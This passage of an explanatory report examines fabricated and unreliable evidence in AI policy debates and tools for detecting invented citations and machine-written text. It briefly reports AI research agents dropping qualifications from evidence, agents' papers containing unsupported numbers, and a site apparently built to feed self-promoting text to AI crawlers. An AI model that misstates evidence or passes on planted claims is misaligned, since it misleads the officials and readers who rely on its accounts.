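The last claim depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that Novus runs the site, an 80 percent chance that, if so, Targeted Victory ordered the AI articles, and an 80 percent chance that, if it did, it was acting for Leading the Future. The chance that all three are true would be only about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each step is likely.

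There are other explanations. Johnston thought more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy, and many of these favored drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican Senate candidates. That fits a public relations firm working for many clients. Novus's president, Patrick Hynes, also regularly shares posts that agree with Leading the Future, so the AI articles could reflect his own opinions. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the connection "not a smoking gun". A contract or payment record would settle the question, but Johnston did not present one.

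Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). As of August, the site had published nothing new since the story broke. This suggests that whoever ran it did not want further attention, but it does not show who they were.

The people who exposed Acutus are on the other side of the argument about regulation. The Midas Project, Encode and PauseAI all criticize AI companies or campaign for tighter rules, and Johnston wrote that the same political network had attacked him through an anonymous account. This matters mainly for the funding claim, where readers have to rely on Johnston's judgment, since anybody could have checked the findings about the code.

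That claim also became stronger as it was repeated. Johnston first wrote that, if he was right, the super PAC "may be using" Acutus, then that OpenAI itself "now appears to be funding" such an operation. PauseAI told its readers that the ownership appeared to trace back to OpenAI. But a donation by the company's president to a political committee does not make the company the owner of a website. People dropped the qualifications here without help from AI, but the AI research agents tested by Singha Roy and colleagues also dropped qualifications when they summarized evidence.

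Few people seem to have read Acutus, which had almost no traffic or social media engagement. It may have been meant partly for AI models. The site gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to copy it and included a file for language models that described it as "independent journalism". A search-augmented model that relied on this description could pass the articles on to people who had never heard of the site. Johnston does not report that any model did so.

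These cases cannot show which side of the AI debate fabricates more, because the number of known cases on each side depends partly on who has been looking. Opponents of Minnesota's law caught the error in the law's defense, and critics of AI companies caught Acutus. The problems also don't all come from campaigners. A 2026 report on AI by the consulting firm KPMG had problems with its sources too.

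### The MIT study of AI in the laboratory

Evidence about AI can also be unreliable without any sign that a machine invented it. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He claimed that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists, one group at a time, in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents.

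These were striking results on whether AI can speed up research and economic growth, a question that matters to governments. The paper also reported that 82 percent of the scientists had become less satisfied with their jobs, a finding that people worried about AI's effect on work could cite. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the study before it had passed peer review.

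In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised concerns with the two economists, who reported the concerns to MIT. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the public archive to remove the paper and said the author was no longer at the university. MIT cited student privacy rules and did not publish the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was wrong with the data.

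Anyone who cited the paper before then could have made all the usual checks. It would have passed an existence check, because the paper was real and so was its author, a student at a leading university. It would also have passed a support check, because it reported the numbers people quoted from it. The problem was in the data, which came from an unnamed company and which readers could not examine.

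## How could fabricated evidence make AI policy worse informed?

An invented study can mislead officials who believe it. It can also do harm even if no official acts on it. Officials may grow wary and discount genuine research, spend their time checking references, or overlook careful submissions among thousands of low-effort ones.

### When officials believe a false finding

A false finding can change a policy only if it reaches an official who believes it and gives it weight. The persuasion experiments suggest that members of the public, at least, can find a false claim about as convincing as a true one. It is less clear how often anything in a submission changes what a government does.

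For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 American agencies between 2016 and 2026. They linked comments to provisions that agencies changed or added after public comment. A language model judged that agencies had adopted wording from 10.8 percent of the comments linked to changed provisions and 26 percent of those linked to added ones. Some agencies may have arrived at the same wording independently, so the comments' true influence could be smaller.

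In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) found weaker signs of influence in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5 percent of the others. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference could have been due to chance, and most revisions affected requirements that no commenter had mentioned.

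Agencies also cite comments without following them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. The paper also cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. An invented statistic would therefore tend to appear in the kind of comment that officials take most seriously. It could plausibly change a detail of a rule, but the chance that any one comment would do so looks small.

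### When readers trust genuine evidence less

A simple calculation illustrates how fabrication can reduce the value of real studies. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about an AI system is as likely to be true as false. If the claim is true, an advocate can find a real study to support it 80 percent of the time. If it is false, an advocate can still find one 20 percent of the time, because research is sometimes wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, seeing a citation should raise the reader's belief from 50 percent to 80 percent:

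0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose that 20 percent of advocates can produce a citation for any claim, inventing one if they have to. A citation then accompanies 84 percent of true claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2) and 36 percent of false ones (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2). Seeing a citation therefore raises belief in a claim only to 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.36), or 70 percent.

| Advocates who can always produce a citation | True claims with a citation | False claims with a citation | Belief after seeing a citation |
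|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 2% | 80.4% | 21.6% | 79% |
| 20% | 84% | 36% | 70% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

These results hold only if the reader knows how common such advocates are but cannot recognize them, and if such advocates are equally common on the true and false sides of an argument. The reader must also see only one citation, leave it unchecked and have no other evidence. Real readers are rarely in this position, and few do the calculation.

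In the last row, an honest advocate with a genuine study moves the reader by 10 points instead of 30. A reader who hasn't noticed the problem still moves to 80 percent, which is too confident. Readers can also be too suspicious. If 2 percent of advocates invent sources but a reader assumes that half do, the reader moves only to 60 percent when the evidence justifies 79. Audits of research papers found invented references in roughly 0.4 to 2.6 percent of papers. If a similarly small share of advocates invent sources, policymakers could lose more information through exaggerated suspicion than through the inventions themselves.

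The one clear example of such a loss in AI policy is the Minnesota deepfake case, where the judge excluded all of Jeff Hancock's testimony because it contained invented citations, even though his claims might have been accurate. The judge reasonably discounted one expert, but this doesn't show a general loss of trust in citations.

Studies of hiring suggest a more general loss of information when AI helps people write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labor platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Employers had been more likely to call back applicants whose letters closely fitted the job. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between fit and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and employers paid more attention to work histories. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com to simulate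 a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before language models, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

Citations should remain more informative than cover letters, because readers can look up a cited source, while a cover letter mainly shows effort and ability. But readers who do not look up the sources may rely on reputation, as the employers did. An unknown researcher with a sound study would then lose influence to institutions that officials already know, including the large AI companies those officials may want to regulate.

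General distrust of evidence also favors government inaction. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* mentions the argument that calls for "evidence-based" policy can delay regulation. If officials believe every study a little less, a party that wants delay can argue for it more easily, whether or not it fabricated any evidence.

### When checking takes up experts' time

The consultation on the US AI Action Plan shows how much there can be to check. In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited ideas for the plan, which would set out the Trump administration's priorities for AI. The think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 10,068 submissions, about 93 percent of them from individuals. The total received was higher, because NITRD, the federal program that published the responses, had removed duplicates and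 irrelevant submissions. IFP identified 721 submissions from organizations as the most likely to contain substantive proposals.

Nobody appears to have counted the references in those 721 submissions, but a rough estimate is possible from other comments on AI. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. A company's comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university's comment of the same length cited nearly ten. At those rates, 721 submissions would contain between 2,900 and 6,900 references.

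Assuming it takes five minutes to check that a source exists, one person would need 6 to 14 weeks to check them all. Assuming it takes an hour to read a source and see whether it supports the claim, the same person would need about one and a half to three and a half years. Submissions closed on March 15 and the plan came out on July 23, so a small team could check that every source exists but could read only the ones it meant to rely on.

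Selective checking is sensible and keeps the work far below these totals. Still, an advocate can invent a reference in seconds, while a specialist who searches for it loses time that could go to reading a real study. Zhao and colleagues expect policy documents to be harder to check than scientific papers, because factual claims in policy memos have no equivalent of a citation index. Officials can therefore be expected to lose time to invented sources, but no study seems to have measured how much.

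### When volume hides the careful submissions

The number of public comments sent to American agencies was growing long before ChatGPT. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts the comments published on regulations.gov, the main federal website for them. The yearly average was about 46,000 from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals attract most of the comments. Marcum and Paine, who both used to answer public comments as federal officials, write that high totals can hide the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

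In the AI Action Plan consultation, the careful submissions were fairly easy to find. IFP reports that over 90 percent of the individual submissions were extremely short and had no substantive proposals. Excluding submissions from individuals leaves a manageable number, but it also excludes any independent researcher who wrote under their own name. Length is becoming a less useful filter too, because a language model can expand a one-sentence complaint into three polished pages.

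Most of those pages might contain little evidence, real or invented. When Spangher and colleagues asked language models for feedback on proposed rules, the models wrote broad criticisms that lacked the details, citations and personal experience found in human comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the machine-written feedback matched points that people had made. A campaign could ask a model to add footnotes, but ordinary use may fill a consultation with vague text more than with fake studies.

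At least seven American agencies report that they already use AI to analyze the comments they receive. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposal, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. The National Law Review reports that one EPA regional office has tested AI for summarizing comments and drafting replies. In October 2025 the EPA also said that it might use AI to help read and answer comments on certain rules (Chemnick, 2025, *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*).

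The effect depends on what the software keeps. If it only counts supporters and opponents, it discards their evidence, and a careful analysis counts the same as a slogan. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) favors grouping comments by the issue they raise, which could also flag near-duplicates and reduce the work for staff. Grouping would preserve a rare technical point unless the software merged it into a larger group. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), fears that officials could tell an AI system to ignore comments on subjects they dislike.

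Authorities have dismissed responses in batches in German consultations on environmental impact and a Japanese consultation on energy plans. These are among 84 cases from 11 countries in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. A dismissed batch can include a sound submission that resembles the rest, though the study does not report that this happened. The strain on governments has been moderate so far, and the cases do not prove that AI caused the surges.

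There is little sign that officials based the AI Action Plan's content on how many people raised an issue. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised concerns about copyright, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, yet the plan does not mention it. The plan includes several things that many organizations requested, such as AI education and investment in the power grid. Perhaps officials read the organizations' submissions more closely, or perhaps the administration wanted those things anyway.

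### Is AI policy more exposed than other fields?

Work on AI policy relies heavily on research that has not been peer reviewed. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 41.9 percent of research citations were to papers that were still preprints when the comment arrived. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, found that the share of American papers on AI and policy citing an arXiv preprint rose from 2.78 percent in 2015 to 37.78 percent in 2024. Language models invent more references when asked for recent work, which is what people writing about AI usually want. Readers are also less likely to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title if it is recent.

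Much of the important evidence comes from companies with a stake in the outcome. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists selective disclosure and industry's entanglement with research among the reasons the evidence on AI is biased. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that researchers who study technology face lenient rules on disclosing industry funding. A drug company has to give the American regulator its trial data before it can sell a new medicine, but someone who doubts an AI company's figure about how customers use its product usually has no data to examine. Medicine also has organizations such as Cochrane to weigh the research as a whole, while AI has no single body able to form an expert consensus.

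Other features of AI policy offer some protection. Preprints are free to read and have permanent identifiers, so anyone can quickly check whether a cited one exists. Many AI researchers publish their code and test questions, and the field has plenty of critics with the skill to rerun an experiment on an open-weight model. A computer scientist questioned the MIT study of AI in the laboratory about two months after its release. AI policy debates also attract well-funded opponents who can gain by exposing each other's mistakes.

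Together, these features make an invented paper relatively easy to expose in AI policy if somebody checks, but unreliable data from an unnamed company, as in the MIT study, is much harder to expose.

### The skeptical case

Advocates used weak evidence long before language models existed. Tran and colleagues cite a 2017 study of comments on American tobacco rules, which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on research that lacked peer review or came from people with conflicts of interest. A review of medical texts, mostly from before ChatGPT, found major errors in 8 percent of statements that cited a source. Officials used to unreliable citations may already discount them, so a few more would change little.

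Citing sources in comments may also be a minor way to influence policy. Some scholars have warned of information capture, in which companies could gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone achieve this. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as company comments of the same length. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and a firm whose lobbyists meet with officials has little need to fabricate a study.

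AI also makes citations easier to check. George argues that governments could automate much of the tracing of references. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that half of advocates invent a source whenever they have no real one, and software catches nine in ten of the inventions. Belief after seeing a citation that passes would then recover from 60 to 77 percent. The gain would shrink if dishonest advocates switched to citing real papers that do not support their claims. Zhao and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about software that detects nonexistent references, but consider misrepresented ones far harder to detect.

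No study has yet shown that an AI policy decision changed because somebody believed an invented source. This is the skeptics' best argument, and it is what we would expect if the effect were small. But it is limited evidence, because few researchers have looked and an invention that worked would probably have escaped notice. The known harm in South Africa and Minnesota came from other people discovering that the sources did not exist. South Africa's government lost nearly a year on its AI policy, and Minnesota's lost an expert witness.

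## How well can invented sources and machine-written text be detected?

The most direct way to catch an invented source is to check whether it exists. A person can check a single reference by searching for its title. When a consultation has thousands of references, software has to do most of the searching, and people then look into whatever it cannot find.

### How an existence check works

Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier for their audit of computer science conferences. It handles each reference in this order:

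1. A parser splits the reference into title, authors, year and place of publication.
2. The program looks for the title among references it has already confirmed, then in DBLP (a catalog of computer science publications) and Google Scholar.
3. If it finds no match, it searches the wider web, which may have reports and very recent papers that the catalogs lack.
4. If that fails too, a language model rereads the original reference in case the parser garbled the title, and the program repeats the searches.
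5. The program scores the title's similarity to the closest match from 0 to 1, and flags the reference if the score is 0.9 or lower.
6. People search for the flagged works by hand.

The similarity score between two titles drops with each character that must change to turn one into the other. An 80-character title can have about seven wrong characters, roughly one word, and still pass the 0.9 cut-off. Only 0.4 percent of references from published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3 percent of references supplied by language models. A higher cut-off would catch more invented titles that resemble real ones, but it would also flag more genuine references with typing errors.

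The team checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no errors. This suggests that the program misses few errors, but the rate could still be as high as about 0.7 percent, or roughly 16,000 missed errors in an audit of 2.2 million references.

### Why a missing record does not prove invention

A search can miss a real source because databases have gaps and authors shorten titles. One 2021 paper cited an article called "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which reviewers could not find in Google Scholar or DBLP. After a long search, they found it under a much longer title that spelled out both abbreviations.

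Checking the publication where a cited work supposedly appeared gives stronger proof that the work was invented. Another reference placed a paper called "Heimdallr" in the proceedings of a 2021 conference on operating systems, but the reviewers went through the complete proceedings and found no such paper. News24 similarly asked journal editors whether they had published the articles cited in South Africa's draft AI policy. This method works for journals and conferences because they have complete tables of contents. Policy documents also cite internal reports and web pages that have since disappeared, and nobody keeps a full list of those.

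Software can wrongly flag genuine references when it treats a missing database record as proof that a reference is invented. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested reference checkers on *HALLMARK*, a set of 2,526 genuine and faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of the genuine references when judging from memory and 43.1 percent when it could look them up. The models with lookup tools tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no match, although many genuine papers are missing from at least one database. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or a record contradicts its details, and leaving other doubtful cases to a person.

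Recent papers cause more false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1 percent of genuine references in the main test, which mostly used papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9 percent of those from 2024 and 2025. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were trained on more recent text, did about as well on newer papers as on older ones. Databases also take time to add new work. Existence checks are therefore likely to raise more false alarms in AI policy, where people often cite new preprints, than in a field that relies on older articles.

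### Why most flags can be false alarms

Invented references are rare, so even an accurate checker can produce many flags that are wrong. Suppose that 39 of 10,000 references are invented, which is the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. A checker catches all 39 and wrongly flags only 0.4 percent of the other 9,961, or about 40. It has then produced 79 flags, and half of them are false:

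39 ÷ (39 + 40) ≈ 49 percent correct

Real checkers make more mistakes than that. The table applies error rates from the main *HALLMARK* test to the same 10,000 references. The three language models worked from memory. The two-stage system looked references up with a program and passed only the unresolved ones to Sonnet 4.6.

| Checker | Invented references caught (of 39) | Genuine references flagged (of 9,961) | Flags that are correct |
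|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical checker | 39 | 40 | 49% |
| Two-stage system | 39 | 369 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 498 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 | 1,534 | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 6,993 | 0.5% |

Kim and colleagues developed the two-stage system's lookup program alongside the test, so they treat its result as the best anyone could expect. They also calculated that at a rate of 2 percent, which they consider realistic for conference submissions, about 16 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be correct. This was the best result among the 13 checkers they had not designed.

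False-alarm rates are unstable. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of a set of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4 percent of the same set in September. Rewording the instructions shifted a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. An agency that adopts a checker would have to keep testing it on references known to be real.

The conference audit shows the same problem in practice. After the team discarded references that the software had misread, only 739 of the 2,530 remaining flags (29 percent) were correct. False alarms outnumbered real finds by more than two to one, even though they amounted to just 0.08 percent of all the references checked.

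In a month of manual work, 16 research assistants checked every flag at least twice, which comes to roughly half an hour per check if they worked full time. A person can often confirm an ordinary reference in a few minutes, but flagged references take longer because a search has already failed to find them. Without the software, the team would have had to search for 2.2 million references by hand.

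### What current tools miss

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools in July 2026 on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found faults in 33, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a bad DOI.

| Tool | Faulty references found (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
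| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Hallucinator was the only tool whose flags were right more often than wrong, and only slightly, in a collection where nearly a third of the references had faults. Far fewer of the flags would be right in an ordinary bibliography, where faults are rarer. The tools misread PDFs, mishandled incomplete records and searched databases that did not cover every work. The test was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other documents.

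In *HALLMARK*, most checkers did worst on titles that differ from a real one by a word or two and on real titles attached to the wrong authors. Programs that compare only titles, such as CiteVerifier, cannot catch the second kind, which made up more than half of the inventions in the computing education audit. Which checker performs best also depends on whether such errors count as inventions or as misattributed citations, and conferences have not agreed on a definition.

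Chatbots can do worse than chance at judging whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models with web search turned on to check 100 references, half of them valid, and the models were right 38 percent of the time on average. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56 percent by calling almost everything invalid. Newer models did much better in *HALLMARK*, where Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6 percent of the faulty references but also flagged 16.1 percent of the genuine ones.

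Some high detection scores don't account for false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a tool caught 94 of the 100 invented references found at NeurIPS 2025. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged every reference would have caught all 100.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested their tool, CiteTracer, on two sets of references. It caught 97.1 percent of 957 fabricated references, most of them from papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected for containing them. It also correctly classified 97.1 percent of 2,450 constructed references, which included genuine ones. CiteTracer can return a third verdict, "potential", when the evidence is inconclusive, for example because the source is not an academic work. That option would suit policy documents, which cite many non-academic sources, but the constructed references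 included none, so the result shows little about how well the tool would handle a bibliography full of government reports.

Tests on constructed references can also overstate a checker's accuracy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that a system called CiteAudit was 97 percent accurate on generated references but 90 percent on real cases. The *CiteAudit* paper (2026) notes that many competing checkers are closed commercial products whose accuracy outsiders cannot reproduce. A department that buys one may have to run its own test.

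### Checks that need no database

Naser proposes asking several language models the same question and keeping only the references that at least two of them give. A model tends to produce a paper it has learned well each time, while an invented reference is one of many possible combinations, so another model is unlikely to produce the same one. Across ten models, titles given by only one matched a real record 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 87.4 percent for titles given by two and 95.6 percent for those given by three or more. Asking one model three times also helped. Of the references that appeared at least twice, 88.9 percent were real, compared with 28.6 percent of those that appeared once.

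These rates may be too high. If they include the exercise in which models picked papers from supplied lists, some of the agreement came from the lists. Models from one company also tend to cite the same papers, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. Filtering by agreement favors famous works and would discard many genuine local evaluations that only one model cited, and a policy brief may need those. The method is more useful to someone drafting a brief than to an official who receives one, because the official has a finished list of references to check.

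Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, with 27 features such as the length of the title and the number of authors. Its AUC was 0.876, which means that a randomly chosen invented reference would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one about 88% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1. For references from models whose output was not in the training data, the AUC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 to 0.916.

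An AUC does not measure what share of flagged references would actually be invented when invented references are rare. The classifier was also trained on Naser's original labels, in which many slightly garbled references to real works were marked as invented. It can help people decide which references to look up first, but a low score would be poor grounds for accusing an author.

### Finding and replacing dead links

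Web addresses are easier to test than references to articles, because a program can try to open them. A free tool called urlhealth sorts each address into one of four groups: live, dead but once archived, probably invented (dead with no archived copy), or unknown. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports a test in which three models answered 435 questions with the tool and could replace any bad addresses before finishing.

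| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably underestimates. The tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses, often because a website blocked it or required payment. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser and found that 11 percent were dead. If that share held for each model, the rates in the right-hand column would rise by one to two percentage points. The paper also classes 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented, perhaps because that count includes addresses the model proposed and later dropped. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 addresses per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main study, so it may have improved partly by citing less.

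A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, benefited much less. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, and 7.5 percent of its final links did not work. Even for the better models, a working link shows only that a page exists.

### Does the source support the claim?

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding before verifying*. Suppose a brief states that "lower speed limits have cut deaths in several cities, so the council should adopt them here", and cites a study of road deaths. The study supports the claim about deaths, but a program that checks the whole sentence against the study may report an error. Other sentences combine several findings, only some of which are in the source, or describe a finding from a different point of view than the source does.

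One citation-checking system first has a language model rewrite the citing sentence so that it contains only what the source should support. The model then picks up to ten relevant sentences from the full text, and a classifier labels the citation as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The final test used 144 of the 1,444 information science citations that three experts had labeled.

The best automatic version had a macro F1 score of 0.69, up from 0.60 without the rewriting. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, each of which combines how often the system is right when it uses the label with how many of the true cases it finds. The average gives each label equal weight, so poor results on the errors still lower the score even though most citations are accurate. When people did the rewriting and picked the evidence, the best score rose only to 0.75, so the software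 has trouble judging whether a passage supports a claim even when it has the right passage.

Software can check citations for about 1.2 cents each. Checking the 2,900 to 6,900 sources that organizations may have cited in their submissions on the US AI Action Plan would cost $35 to $84, while one person would need years to read them. But the software needs the full text of every source, and people would still have to check the citations it flags.

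Experts do not always agree on the right answer either. In *VetScore* (2026), veterinary specialists judged whether excerpts supported claims about animal health. Their agreement was 0.623 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *GANDR* (2026) compared a legal support checker with two people trained in law, using four labels, and found that they matched exactly in 45.8 percent of cases. They often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong with the citation.

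Requiring a word-for-word quotation from the source makes a claim easier to check, because a program can confirm that the quotation is there, but the requirement does not make the claim correct. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back medical claims with quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported 33.8 to 79.0 percent of the claims that had them, and partially supported most of the rest.

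Unsupported numbers are also hard to detect. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number missed 87 to 95 percent of these errors. The team's stricter program also checked the number's context. People upheld 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but they could also trace more than half of the numbers it did not approve. As with a missing database record, a failure to confirm a number is a reason to look further but does not show that the number is false.

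Support checks have an advantage over existence checks because the errors they look for are much more common. Suppose a checker catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound citations. If 8 percent of citations have a major error, as Baethge and Jergas found in medicine, 41 percent of its flags are right. If the error rate is 0.39 percent, only 3 percent of its flags are right. The error rate may be higher still among statements written by a language model. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which about 30 percent of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in their sources.

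### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. It uses only the finished text, unlike systems based on watermarks or signed files. It usually returns a label and a score. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that nobody can check that result against evidence, whereas a plagiarism checker points to a matching passage that people can compare.

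Detectors of machine-written text vary widely in accuracy. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, who tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday kinds of writing. Openly available detectors mistook up to 78 percent of human text for machine text. When the auditors allowed at most 0.5 percent of human texts to be flagged, only one commercial product could detect machine text. If people had written all 10,068 submissions on the AI Action Plan without help, a detector at the 0.5 percent limit would wrongly flag up to 50 of them, while one with the worst rate in the audit would flag more than 7,800.

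People's accuracy varies just as much. The same paper mentions a study in which five people who used language models every day made one mistake on 300 articles. In a Japanese web survey, participants recognized human writing 31.5 percent of the time, while a statistical analysis of style was 99.8 percent accurate on the same texts. A staff member's feeling that a letter "sounds like ChatGPT" could be excellent evidence or worse than chance, depending on the person's experience.

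A 2026 study cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* found that, across sixteen detectors, essays by people learning English were more likely to be wrongly labeled as machine-written. *Style as a Confound* (2026) links such errors to a narrower vocabulary, simpler sentences and more repetition, which make text more predictable. Many detectors treat predictable text as a sign of a machine.

The bias against non-native writers may not exist in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the pattern in English. Turnitin has reported that its own detector's results differ significantly between native and non-native writers of English only in texts of under 300 words. Even if that is right, the bias could still affect public consultations, where many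 comments are shorter than that. There is also concern about bias against autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

Even a correct result from an AI-text detector would not show whether the evidence in a text is true. Badalova and Mayr consider general detectors unsuitable for checking citations because these tools do not look up the references. A detector may flag an accurate letter that a resident had a chatbot translate, and it should not flag a lobbyist's text about a study he invented without software. If 89 percent of recent biomedical papers show traces of help from a language model and one in 277 contains an invented reference, a perfect detector would flag about 890 of every 1,000 papers. At most four of those flagged would contain an invented reference of the kind the *Lancet* audit could find.

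## Which safeguards on sources and authorship work?

Detection starts after someone has sent a document. Governments, courts, journals and AI companies have also introduced technical marks and rules that apply earlier, when people draft or submit it. Each measure can prove only certain things. The council in the speed-limit example could reasonably ask five separate questions about the brief that cites "Oduya and Pratley, 2021".

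| What the council wants to know | Safeguard | What it misses | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the file? | Signed content record (C2PA) | Files that have lost their record | Argued |
| Did a machine write it? | Text watermark (SynthID) | Short or rewritten text, and unmarked models | Argued |
| Did a real person send it? | Identity check | False claims by real people | Argued |
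| Does the source exist? | Identifier and automatic lookup | Real sources that do not support the claim | Measured in tests of software, not in consultations |
| Does the source support the claim? | Quoted passage with a page number | Quotations out of context | Partly measured, in tests of language models |

### Signed files and watermarked text

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an open standard for attaching a signed record to a file. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI companies use it. Software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would change if even one pixel did. It puts the hash in the record with details such as which program made the file, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and recalculate the hash to see whether the file has changed since.

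The record is part of the file's metadata, so it is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to strip it, so a missing record does not prove tampering. Even when the record is intact, the content may be false, since a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a forged letter.

A text watermark is in the wording itself, so it survives copying and pasting. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic has adapted for its Claude models, uses the choices that a language model would otherwise make at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where a random number would normally decide between "overcast" and "grey". Watermarking replaces that random number with one determined by a secret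 key and the few preceding words. The text looks ordinary, but somebody with the key can test whether the word choices match the key more often than chance would explain.

Marked text is easier to distinguish from unmarked text in longer passages. As a simplified example, suppose that unmarked text matches the key at half of its free choices and marked text at 60 percent. In a passage with 100 free choices, about 3 percent of unmarked texts would reach 60 matches by chance. With 400 free choices, fewer than one in 20,000 would reach 240.

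A model can watermark text only where it has a choice of words, so factual passages carry less of the watermark. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the only correct next word is "Mathematica". The details of a real article are also fixed. An invented reference might carry more of the watermark than a real one, because the model could have chosen many other surnames and titles, but a single reference is too short to test. The European Union's code of practice on marking sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), and many public comments are shorter than that.

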